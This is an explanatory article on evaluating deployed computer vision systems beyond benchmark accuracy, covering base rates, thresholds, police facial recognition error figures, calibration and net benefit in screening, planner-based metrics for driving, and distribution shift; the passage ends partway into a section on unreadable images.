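# Evaluating deployed computer vision systems beyond benchmark accuracy

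## What a benchmark score says, and what it leaves out

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Evaluating a computer vision system means finding out how often it is right, how it goes wrong and what its mistakes lead to. Most evaluations begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled images and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The result is usually a single figure, such as "95% accurate", which is only a small part of what an evaluator needs to know about a system that will affect people.

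The gap between benchmark accuracy and performance in deployment matters most in medicine, law enforcement and transport. Medical software marks suspected disease on X-rays, mammograms and other scans, usually for a doctor to check. Police search databases for an unknown suspect's face or match passers-by against a watchlist, and wrong matches have contributed to the arrest of innocent people. Cars use cameras and software to detect pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles so that they can brake or steer.

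### From an image to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. A computer vision system turns this grid into other numbers. The system is almost always a neural network, a long chain of calculations that developers have adjusted on many example images. A classifier outputs a score for each possible label, such as 0.83 for "cancer". A detector outputs boxes around the objects in a street scene, each with a label and a score. A face recognition system outputs a similarity score for a pair of faces. To turn these scores into yes-or-no decisions, someone has to set a threshold, the score above which the output counts as a detection or a match. The same network makes different mistakes at different thresholds.

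To build a benchmark, researchers collect images, label them and keep some back for testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem that specifies what to predict, a dataset split into training and evaluation images, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its simplest example is MNIST, where the task is to identify handwritten digits. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and the field considers it solved. The most influential benchmark in computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on which the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

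Each test image scores 1 if the system's output disagrees with the label and 0 if it agrees. The error rate is the average of these scores, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

### The four outcomes of a yes/no test

Many deployed systems answer a yes/no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether someone is in the road. Each answer has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a case the system flags, and a false negative (FN) is a case it misses. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a non-case the system leaves unflagged.

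The usual measures are ratios of these counts. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of its alerts that are correct. Computer scientists often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

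Accuracy is easy to misread when a system is looking for something rare. Suppose 6 of 1,000 scans show cancer. A program that labels every scan healthy is right 994 times, so it is 99.4% accurate, but it finds none of the cancers.

Six in 1,000 is a realistic base rate (the share of a system's cases that contain what it is meant to detect). *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports on 1,843,591 digital screening mammograms from the United States, of which 11,212, or 6.1 per 1,000, were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Radiologists flagged 9,822 of those cancers and missed 1,390, and they also flagged 179,730 examinations without cancer. Their accuracy was therefore about 90.2%, while a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 99.4%.

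| Measure | Formula | Program that calls every scan healthy | Radiologists in Onega and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 99.4% | 90.2% |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 87.6% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90.2% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined, as it gives no alerts | 5.2% |

Accuracy equals sensitivity times the base rate, plus specificity times one minus the base rate. With a cancer base rate of 0.6%, specificity gets 99.4% of the weight, so sensitivity, the share of cancers the system finds, hardly affects accuracy.

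The base rate also explains the low figure in the last row. Only about one flagged mammogram in nineteen led to a cancer diagnosis, because even a modest false alarm rate across 1.8 million healthy examinations produces far more false alarms than there are true cases. If half the scans in a test set showed cancer, radiologists with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 90%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains that sensitivity and specificity stay roughly stable from one population to another, while positive predictive value rises and falls with the base rate. A high positive predictive value on a test set full of positive cases therefore doesn't indicate what the value will be in screening.

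Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Monaghan and colleagues give an example that uses a prostate cancer measure rather than an image, but the arithmetic is the same. At a threshold of 0.08, the measure had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Raising the threshold to 0.15 increased specificity to 57% but lowered sensitivity to 72%. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy, and no benchmark contains that information.

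### From a score to a decision

Suppose a hospital buys a system because it scored 95% on a benchmark. The hospital is assuming that its images are like the test images, that the benchmark task is the job it needs done, that all errors are equally serious, and that no one will check the output before it is acted on.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions under which the error on a test set is a sound estimate of the error on further images from the same distribution. The system must be independent of the test images, the images must be independent samples from that distribution, and there must be enough of them. Images from a different scanner or city may well follow a different distribution, and accuracy often falls when the distribution changes.

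Whether the benchmark's task matches the deployed system's task is more a matter of judgement. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, although about a fifth of the photographs have several plausible ones. The scoring rule compensates by accepting the right label anywhere among the system's five best guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a system can then score perfectly on a picture of a miniature schnauzer by guessing that label plus "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while a system that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer and some objects visible in the street behind the dog gets nothing. The mismatch is larger for a car, because a car has to brake in time, while a benchmark may count boxes in still pictures.

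Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as one error each, whatever the circumstances. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vision model that fails to recognise a pedestrian, which may be harmless if the person is on the pavement but fatal if they are crossing the road. A score for the software alone also omits the effect of the people who use it, such as a radiologist who may overrule it or a police officer who may trust it too much.

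Hutchinson and colleagues arrange assumptions of this sort in a chain. An evaluator starts out wanting to understand a model together with its surroundings, and then simplifies six times:

- Only the consequences of using the model matter, not how its makers built it or what obligations they have.
- The surroundings reduce to the model's inputs and the correct answers.
- Once the outputs are known, the inputs no longer matter.
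- A single number can express the benefits and harms to everyone.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data stand in for the data the model will meet.

These simplifications leave only accuracy, P(ŷ′ = y′), the probability that the output equals the label on the test set. Few evaluators make all of these simplifications, but even careful ones make some. Evaluators who test robustness to unusual images, for instance, drop the assumption about test data but often keep all the others.

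The hospital could not base its decision on a performance estimate alone, even a perfect one. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the rule for acting on a score reflect what is at stake, treat subgroups fairly and cause no wider harm. A system with excellent sensitivity could cause wider harm if it sent more patients for biopsy than the hospital could handle.

### What researchers report

Hutchinson and colleagues read 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on vision, to see how models are evaluated in practice. Of the vision papers, 75 came from the 2019 to 2021 meetings of CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and 25 came from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. The language papers came from the 2017 to 2021 meetings of ACL. Of the 200 papers, 195 included a model evaluation.

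Accuracy was the most common type of metric across the two fields, used in 76 papers. Among the 98 vision papers, the most common was the area under a curve (AUC), used in 38, followed by measures of overlap between a predicted region and the correct one (31) and accuracy (29). The AUC summarises performance over a range of thresholds, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether a method tends to rank true cases above non-cases. But a deployed system usually runs at one threshold, and the AUC does not give its error rates there. Most of the common metrics give little or no indication of whether a system's mistakes are misses or false alarms.

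Of the 98 vision papers, 97 tested on images from the same distribution as the training images, and only 25 tested on images from any other distribution. Of the 97 language papers, 28 tested on data from another distribution. Only 16 vision papers showed error bars or any other measure of variation, and 7 reported whether differences between systems were statistically significant. Papers rarely broke results down by subgroup, and none in the sample analysed fairness.

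Hutchinson and colleagues attribute this to researchers' goals rather than carelessness. Researchers mostly want to know whether one learning method beats another, and a test on familiar data is reasonable for that purpose. Problems start when a buyer uses the same kind of test to predict what will happen once a system is installed. The survey covers research papers, not the files that vendors give to hospitals or police forces, so it is evidence about the field's habits and only indirectly about deployment decisions.

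Those habits persisted, at least in medical imaging. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 papers at MICCAI 2023 on segmentation, the task of outlining structures such as tumours. More than half did not assess variability in performance, and only one gave confidence intervals. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) likewise found that most papers at that conference reported no uncertainty, and that accuracy was the most common metric in classification papers. A system that gets 90% of 200 test images right could have a true accuracy from roughly 85% to 94%, a range that is often wider than the gap between rival systems.

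### The trouble with general benchmarks

A benchmark's task may also fail to represent the ability that people take it to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

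A higher score on a benchmark such as ImageNet shows progress in visual understanding as a whole only if the benchmark has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it represents the ability it is supposed to measure. Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet cannot represent that ability. No theory of vision guided the choice of its classes, which come from an English word database made for another purpose and range from dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". The photographs are also skewed towards some countries, with 45% of the images in the 2011 version coming from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. The objects tend to sit in the middle of the frame. They argue that a larger collection would not fix these problems, because any collection is finite and somebody has to choose what goes in.

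The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff has pointed out that the same score can be good enough for one task and not for another. An accuracy of 80% may be fine for classifying irises, but it is too low for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

This argument is strongest against claims of general ability. A test set of mammograms isn't meant to cover vision as a whole, and Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. Evaluators still need to check that a narrow benchmark's images, labels and metric fit the job.

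Models can correctly answer many written benchmark questions about pictures without seeing the pictures. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models with the pictures removed, and they kept, on average, 70–80% of their original accuracy. It also found that the medical benchmarks were more vulnerable to this than the others. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), OpenAI's older model GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a popular benchmark of this type, without the image. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but a high score on such a benchmark is still weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

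### Averages over people

In *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness*, Alsayed (2026) applies the case against single scores to police face recognition. The core of the argument is that equal accuracy can hide different errors. For example, a system might make 150 false matches and miss 50 true ones in one group of 1,000 people, but make 50 false matches and miss 150 true ones in another group of the same size. It is 80% accurate for both groups, so a police force that looks only at accuracy will not notice that innocent people in the first group face three times as many false matches.

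The paper is mainly an argument, with limited new data from one system whose overall accuracy was 75.47%. The system's false positive rate (one minus specificity) ranged from about 20% to 35% across racial groups, and the share of true cases it missed ranged from about 11% to 50% across age groups. Alsayed, who founded an AI assurance company, names neither the system nor the dataset. He reports only the highest and lowest rates and omits the group sizes, which matter because small groups can produce extreme rates by chance. The figures illustrate how an average can hide differences between groups, but they can't be used to estimate those differences in systems that police use.

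### The case for benchmarks

Habit is only part of why benchmarks have survived decades of such criticism. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, concedes all the standard complaints but points out that critics have to explain why competition on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances.

Part of the explanation is practical. Once a test set exists, running another system on it costs little, and anyone with the data can repeat the result. Building the test set may be expensive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million on FERET, a face recognition challenge that ran from 1993 to 1998. But before FERET, few developers reported results on a common set of faces, and buyers had no sound way to compare their products. Raji and colleagues themselves contrast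 challenges like this one, which have a definite application, with vaguer general benchmarks.

A benchmark's ranking of models carries over to new data better than the scores do. When researchers test ImageNet models on other image collections, accuracy often drops sharply, but the order of the models stays much the same. Hardt describes an extreme test called ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. Researchers trained the key network designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

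In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, including classifying camera-trap and satellite images. On several of these tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably perform better. Rankings are also less stable on newer benchmarks that combine many tasks into one score. Hardt notes that adding a few weak models to the comparison on these benchmarks can change the order at the top.

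A hospital choosing among ten products can reasonably use a relevant benchmark to draw up a shortlist, and a developer can use one to check that an update has not made a product worse. A very poor score on a relevant test is a good reason to drop a product without further testing. But the hospital cannot predict from a good score how many healthy women it will recall each week using the chosen product, because that depends on its patients, its scanners, the threshold it sets and what its radiologists do with the alerts.

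## Choosing the errors, thresholds and rates to report

An evaluator who wants to predict how many healthy women a hospital will recall has to start from the recall decision and work back to the software. Before testing, the evaluator should write down which decision the output informs, whom each kind of error harms, what counts as one case, and which threshold the system will run at. Two evaluators who make different choices can publish very different error rates for the same system, even if neither makes a mistake.

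| Use | Decision | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss | Possible units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | Recall a woman for more tests | A healthy woman | A woman with untreated cancer | Image, examination, patient |
| Live facial recognition (matching passers-by against a watchlist in real time) | Stop a passer-by | An innocent person | Possible victims of the wanted person | Comparison, face, alert, stop |
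| Automatic braking | Brake now | Passengers and the driver behind | The pedestrian | Frame, pedestrian, mile |

An error rate can differ substantially depending on whether it is counted per image or per patient. A screening mammogram usually consists of four images. If a system wrongly flags 5% of healthy images, and its errors on the four images are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of healthy women. In practice, errors on the same woman tend to occur together, so the rate would be lower than 19%, but a hospital that took the vendor's 5% as the share of healthy women flagged would still expect too few false alarms.

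### One crowd, two error rates

The problem is clearest in live facial recognition, because so few of the people who pass the camera are being sought. The software compares each face with every photograph on the watchlist and alerts an officer if the similarity score is above the threshold.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system recognises 90% of those 20 (its true positive identification rate), so it correctly flags 18 and misses two. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of the other 99,980 people (its false positive identification rate), or about 10 people. Officers therefore receive about 28 alerts, of which about 10 are wrong.

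If the police report that the system wrongly flagged 0.01% of faces and a civil liberties group reports that 36% of the alerts were wrong, both can be correct. The rate per face is the risk that an innocent passer-by will trigger an alert, while the rate per alert is the chance that an officer who acts on an alert will approach the wrong person.

If *s* is the true positive identification rate, *f* the false positive identification rate and *b* the base rate (here 20 in 100,000), then

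share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

This is one minus the positive predictive value. It depends on the crowd as well as the software:

| False positive rate per face | Watchlisted people in the crowd | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 18 | 100 | 85% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 180 | 10 | 5% |

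The second row shows what might happen if the police lowered the threshold, although in reality a lower threshold would also catch a few more of the 20. The third row has the same software and threshold as the first, but ten times as many wanted people walk past.

The share of passers-by who trigger a wrong alert also depends on the size of the watchlist. At a false match rate of one in ten million comparisons, that share is about 0.01% with 1,000 photographs on the list and about 0.1% with 10,000. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) notes more generally that accuracy tends to fall as the pool of faces grows. An error rate for a face recognition system is therefore hard to interpret without both the threshold and the size of the watchlist.

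### Reading the police figures

An early deployment in Britain did badly by either measure. When Cardiff hosted a Champions League match in 2017, South Wales Police's system produced 2,470 possible matches, and 2,297 were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *False positives draw criticism of Wales police facial recognition use*. The wrong matches made up 93% of alerts and were equivalent to 1.4% of the 170,000 people who attended. The force replied that the technology had led to 450 arrests, none of them based on an incorrect match. Officers check alerts before making arrests, so that record reflects the whole procedure rather than the software alone.

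London's Metropolitan Police carried out ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of Essex University were the independent observers, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. They could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct, Canmetin and colleagues report. An unconfirmed match is not always a wrong one, so this result does not support the common claim that the system was wrong 81% of the time. An officer may dismiss an alert on the screen, or lose the person in the crowd, and never learn who it was. A fair report would list confirmed, wrong and unresolved alerts separately and give the threshold, which was 0.55 in these trials. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy notes that later tests found differences between demographic groups at thresholds below 0.6.

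More recent figures are far better. Police in Western Australia ran a trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and 122 arrests. Nine alerts were incorrect, which the force expresses as 0.00065% and describes as "a high level of system accuracy". That percentage is correct as a share of all faces scanned, but 3.1% of alerts were wrong, or about one in 32.

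The false positive rate that the police reported was about 150 times lower than the 0.1% that Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026), a digital rights group, had warned about on the second day of the trial. The group calculated that a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 false alarms for every 100,000 innocent people scanned. With only one real suspect in the crowd, a police intervention would then have "a 99% probability of targeting an innocent individual". That arithmetic is correct, but at the reported rate, 100,000 scans would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

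The group also complained that police forces publish little audited data from live use, and that complaint still applies to the trial. The force counted the nine errors itself and is carrying out the evaluation internally. It calls its threshold "conservative" but has not published the number, so outsiders cannot properly compare the result with results from elsewhere.

The 122 arrests don't measure accuracy either. A correct alert may lead to a conversation rather than an arrest, as it often did with the 146 registered sex offenders whom officers identified and spoke to. Alerts were also rarer at the Perth Royal Show, with one for every 14,900 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 in the rest of the trial. Perhaps fewer wanted people went to the show, or the police used a different watchlist there.

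The Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras in 24 operations in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 people. The false alert amounts to about 0.0002% of faces or, if each arrest followed a separate correct alert, less than 1% of alerts. The force's announcement of the results, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, instead reports arrests over time, which a police chief can use to judge how productive the cameras were but not how accurate. Statewatch's *England* (2026) points out that outsiders could not check the false-alert figure because the force had not released the full evaluation. When Statewatch asked for it, the force said its annual report, due around October 2026, would cover the project.

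A British Transport Police pilot at London railway stations had a similar error rate per face but a very different error rate per alert. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the pilot scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate an error rate per alert, but the case shows that a system can have a tiny error rate per face and still not be useful.

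| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong per face | Wrong per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | 170,000 (attendance) | 2,470 | 2,297 | 1.4% | 93% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| London stations, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Holyhead, November 2025 | 7,512 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives the figures for Holyhead, a Welsh ferry port, and is closer to what an evaluator needs. For each session it lists the threshold (0.64), the watchlist size, and the number of faces seen and alerts. It also separates incorrect alerts from incorrect interventions, so a reader can tell whether officers acted on an error. The "incorrect alert rate" is zero for every session, so a reader can't tell whether it is calculated per face or per alert.

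Zero errors in a small sample is weak evidence of a very low error rate. If an error has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/*n*. For 7,512 faces, that is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. This is below the project's target of 0.1%, reported in Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*, but the true rate could still be many times the rate in Western Australia.

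None of these rates measures what happened to people after a wrong alert. In Croydon it led to a brief conversation with officers. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom a live system misidentified in London in 2024, described an "intimidating" and "aggressive" stop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* cites cases of wrong matches and arrests, including that of a Tennessee woman who spent nearly six months in jail. Commenting on interim results from Western Australia, Adam Andreotta, who studies the ethics of AI at Curtin University, said success depends on "how innocent people are protected when it gets things wrong" (RTRFM, *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions*, 2026). A police force could publish how many wrong alerts led to a stop, a search or an arrest, and how long each lasted.

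### Why nobody counts the misses

Neither the Western Australian results nor the Holyhead table includes the number of wanted people the cameras failed to recognise. Officers discover a wrong alert when they check the person's identity, but no one notices when a wanted person walks past unrecognised. As a privacy safeguard, the Western Australian system also immediately deleted the data of people it did not match, so no one could look for misses afterwards.

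WA Police Force's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2026) warns that the system may miss young children, people whose faces have changed through surgery or illness, and people whose watchlist photograph is several years old. Yet the performance measures it names for the reviews after each deployment are false alerts and demographic trends. For two Holyhead sessions in February 2026, the table lists an arrest but no alert. Officers may have arrested someone the system missed, or the entry may be a clerical error, but we can't tell which from the table.

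This gap matters because a force that publishes only its false alerts can improve its record by raising the threshold, without showing that the system then misses more wanted people. A system that never gave an alert would have no false alerts to report. The result from the London stations is ambiguous for the same reason. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist passed through, or perhaps the system missed everyone who did.

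Evaluators can measure misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras in the crowd. If volunteers make 200 passes and the system recognises them on 180, the estimated true positive identification rate is 90%. The estimate applies to real suspects only if the volunteers' photographs are as old and as low in quality as those on a real watchlist, and if the volunteers don't deliberately look into the cameras.

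### Calibration and net benefit in medicine

Medical software often gives a doctor a score that looks like a probability, such as 0.2 for cancer. A system is calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that about 20% of those who score around 0.2 have cancer. To check this, an evaluator groups patients with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share who had cancer.

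A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC does not change, but a patient with a 40% risk now appears to have a 20% risk.

A change in the base rate can do similar damage. Suppose developers calibrate a system on a collection in which half the scans show cancer, and a hospital then uses it for screening, where 6 in 1,000 do. In the developers' collection, a score of 0.9 raises the odds of cancer from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1, multiplying them by 9. In screening, the odds start at 6 to 994. If cancers and healthy tissue look the same in both places, the same score raises them to 54 to 994, which is a risk of about 5%. A doctor who took the 0.9 literally would overestimate the risk by a factor of more than 17.

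If the scores are calibrated, choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more case. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is at least *p*ₜ, the threshold probability. For a patient whose risk is exactly *p*ₜ, the doctor considers a biopsy and no biopsy equally good. If *B* is the benefit of a biopsy to someone with cancer and *H* is its harm to someone without, then *p*ₜ*B* = (1 − *p*ₜ)*H*, so *H*/*B* = *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ). A threshold of 5% gives a ratio of 1 to 19, so the doctor would accept 19 needless biopsies to find one cancer.

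Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built a measure on this ratio in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). For *n* patients,

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*ₜ/(1 − *p*ₜ)

Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient after a deduction for false positives. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 have cancer. System A finds 50 of the cancers and causes 500 needless recalls, while system B finds 54 and causes 900. Accuracy favours A, by 94.9% to 90.9%. Net benefit favours A or B depending on how many needless recalls people would accept to find one cancer:

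| Needless recalls accepted per cancer found | *p*ₜ | Net benefit of A, per 10,000 women | Net benefit of B | Recall everyone | Recall no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0% | 40 | 36 | −139 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.5% | 47.5 | 49.5 | 10 | 0 |

B finds four more cancers but makes 400 more recalls, so it is the better system for anyone who would accept more than 100 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. A decision curve makes this comparison across a range of thresholds. The evaluator sets the system's threshold to each value of *p*ₜ in turn, recalculates the net benefit and plots it beside the lines for recalling everyone and recalling no one. Where the system's curve falls below either line, the hospital would do better without the system.

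The calculation needs the cancer rate among the hospital's own patients, since a test set with a higher rate will inflate the result. Net benefit also combines gains for some women with harms to others, and it treats every cancer found as equally valuable, although some would never have caused harm. Its advantage over accuracy is that the hospital must state how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms.

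### When the unit is a frame of video

A video camera records many frames a second, and an error in one of them may not matter. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes how the company's researchers dealt with this in the PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses for children born blind. The glasses identify people nearby and speak each person's name so that it seems to come from where that person is.

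The developers combined an established model for locating people with a face recognition algorithm that had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. On realistic recordings, where people did not always face the camera, the combined system recognised only 10% of people. The developers then used ten measures and found two especially valuable. One was the time between a person appearing in a frame and the child hearing their name, which mattered because the glasses were meant to let the child say hello first. The other was the number of false identifications lasting three or more frames, because the system corrected shorter ones itself.

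The developers also learned which errors mattered by watching people use the glasses. If the system missed someone because a child using the glasses was facing that person's chest, the child could look up and try again. But users were confused when the system named people who had already left, so the developers concentrated on reducing those false identifications. Police cameras have no such feedback, since a person on a watchlist has no reason to give the camera another view.

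Frames are also a poor unit for evaluating a car's detector. Suppose a detector finds pedestrians in 90% of the frames in which they appear. It might miss each pedestrian in an occasional frame, and software that tracks objects over time can fill those gaps. Or it might find nine pedestrians in every frame and never detect the tenth, whom the car could then hit and kill. The rate per frame is the same in both cases. Standard detection scores also tend to give a parked car on the far side of the road the same weight as a child stepping off the kerb.

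Jonah Philion, Amlan Kar and Sanja Fidler proposed an alternative in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, to predict where human drivers would go given a map and the objects around them. They then ran it twice on each scene, once with the correct objects and once with those the detector had found. Each run gives a probability distribution over the car's future positions, and the score is the difference between the two distributions:

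PKL = *D*ₖₗ( *P*(path | correct objects) ‖ *P*(path | detected objects) )

*D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A PKL score of zero means that the detector's errors did not change the plan. Missing a car directly ahead usually gives a high score, and missing one parked far away gives a score close to zero. When PKL and standard scores ranked the severity of errors differently, human judges usually agreed with the PKL ranking.

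PKL's weakness is that the score depends on the planner. If the planner has learned to respond too little to cyclists, a detector that misses them will get a good score. PKL also measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone, 2022) keeps conventional error measures but gives more weight to errors about the road users that most affect the planner's costs. This makes it easier to see which errors matter, but the weights still depend on a planner.

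In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tim Schreier and colleagues tested whether such scores predict how well a car drives. They ran a range of detectors in a complete driving system in a simulator, where each mistake could affect what happened next. The nuScenes detection score, which combines detection with errors in properties such as position and speed, predicted driving performance better than average precision, the usual benchmark measure. The researchers advised against relying on planner-based scores alone. A developer can use both kinds of score to find a detector's weaknesses, but still has to test the whole system in simulation and can't convert either kind into crashes per mile.

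## Testing on the images and conditions the system will meet

A hospital may have older scanners or sicker patients than those its software was tested on, and a car may encounter fog that was absent from its test images. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for such differences between test images and the images a system receives in use. The main way to measure their effect is external validation, which means testing the system on data from places or times not used in building it.

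For an organisation that plans to use a system, the procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the intended setting: who or what appears in the images, which cameras take them, who operates the cameras, in what light, and how large any database is.
2. Collect cases from that setting in the order they arrive, instead of picking clear examples.
3. Keep images that the system can't read in the count.
4. Repeat the test at sites that supplied no training data.
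5. Vary the conditions that are likely to change, such as light, weather, camera, blur and database size, and report each result separately.

### Two early experiments

Even a careful copy of a test set can be harder than the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and hired workers on the same online platform to check them. Every existing model was less accurate on the 10,000 new images. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When the right label only had to be among five guesses, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

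Recht and colleagues split the change into three parts. Let *L* be the error rate, *S* and *S*′ the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ the much larger pools of images that each one represents. Then

*L*(*S*′) − *L*(*S*) = [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*S*)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*S*′) − *L*(*D*′)]

| Part | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *L*(*D*) − *L*(*S*) | Developers have tuned their models to the old test images | Unlikely: newer models had more chance to adapt, but lost slightly less accuracy |
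| *L*(*D*′) − *L*(*D*) | The new images differ systematically from the old ones | Likely: the easiest candidate images gave almost the original accuracies |
| *L*(*S*′) − *L*(*D*′) | The new sample happened to be hard | Too small: about one percentage point either way |

The drop came mostly from distribution shift, although the researchers had tried hard to avoid it. Small choices about which photographs to keep were enough to cause the shift. The models still ranked in almost the same order, as ImageNet models usually do on new images.

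Hospitals differ from one another much more than those two sets of photographs did. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or from both. They tested the models on new X-rays from those hospitals and from a hospital network in Indiana. The table gives the AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

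| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The highest figure, 0.931, is misleading because the same model scored only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. Pooling the hospitals raised the score because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have scored 0.861. A network could learn something like this rule, since in the same study a network identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. An evaluator who combines sites should therefore also publish the result for each site.

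The Indiana results are uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Some of the differences between sites may also come from the labels, because software labelled the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays from doctors' written reports, while people labelled the Indiana ones.

### Counting the images a system cannot read

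A test set usually contains only images that someone has judged good enough to label, but clinics can't be that selective. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that were using a Google system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. They found that the image quality the model required conflicted with what the clinics could achieve.

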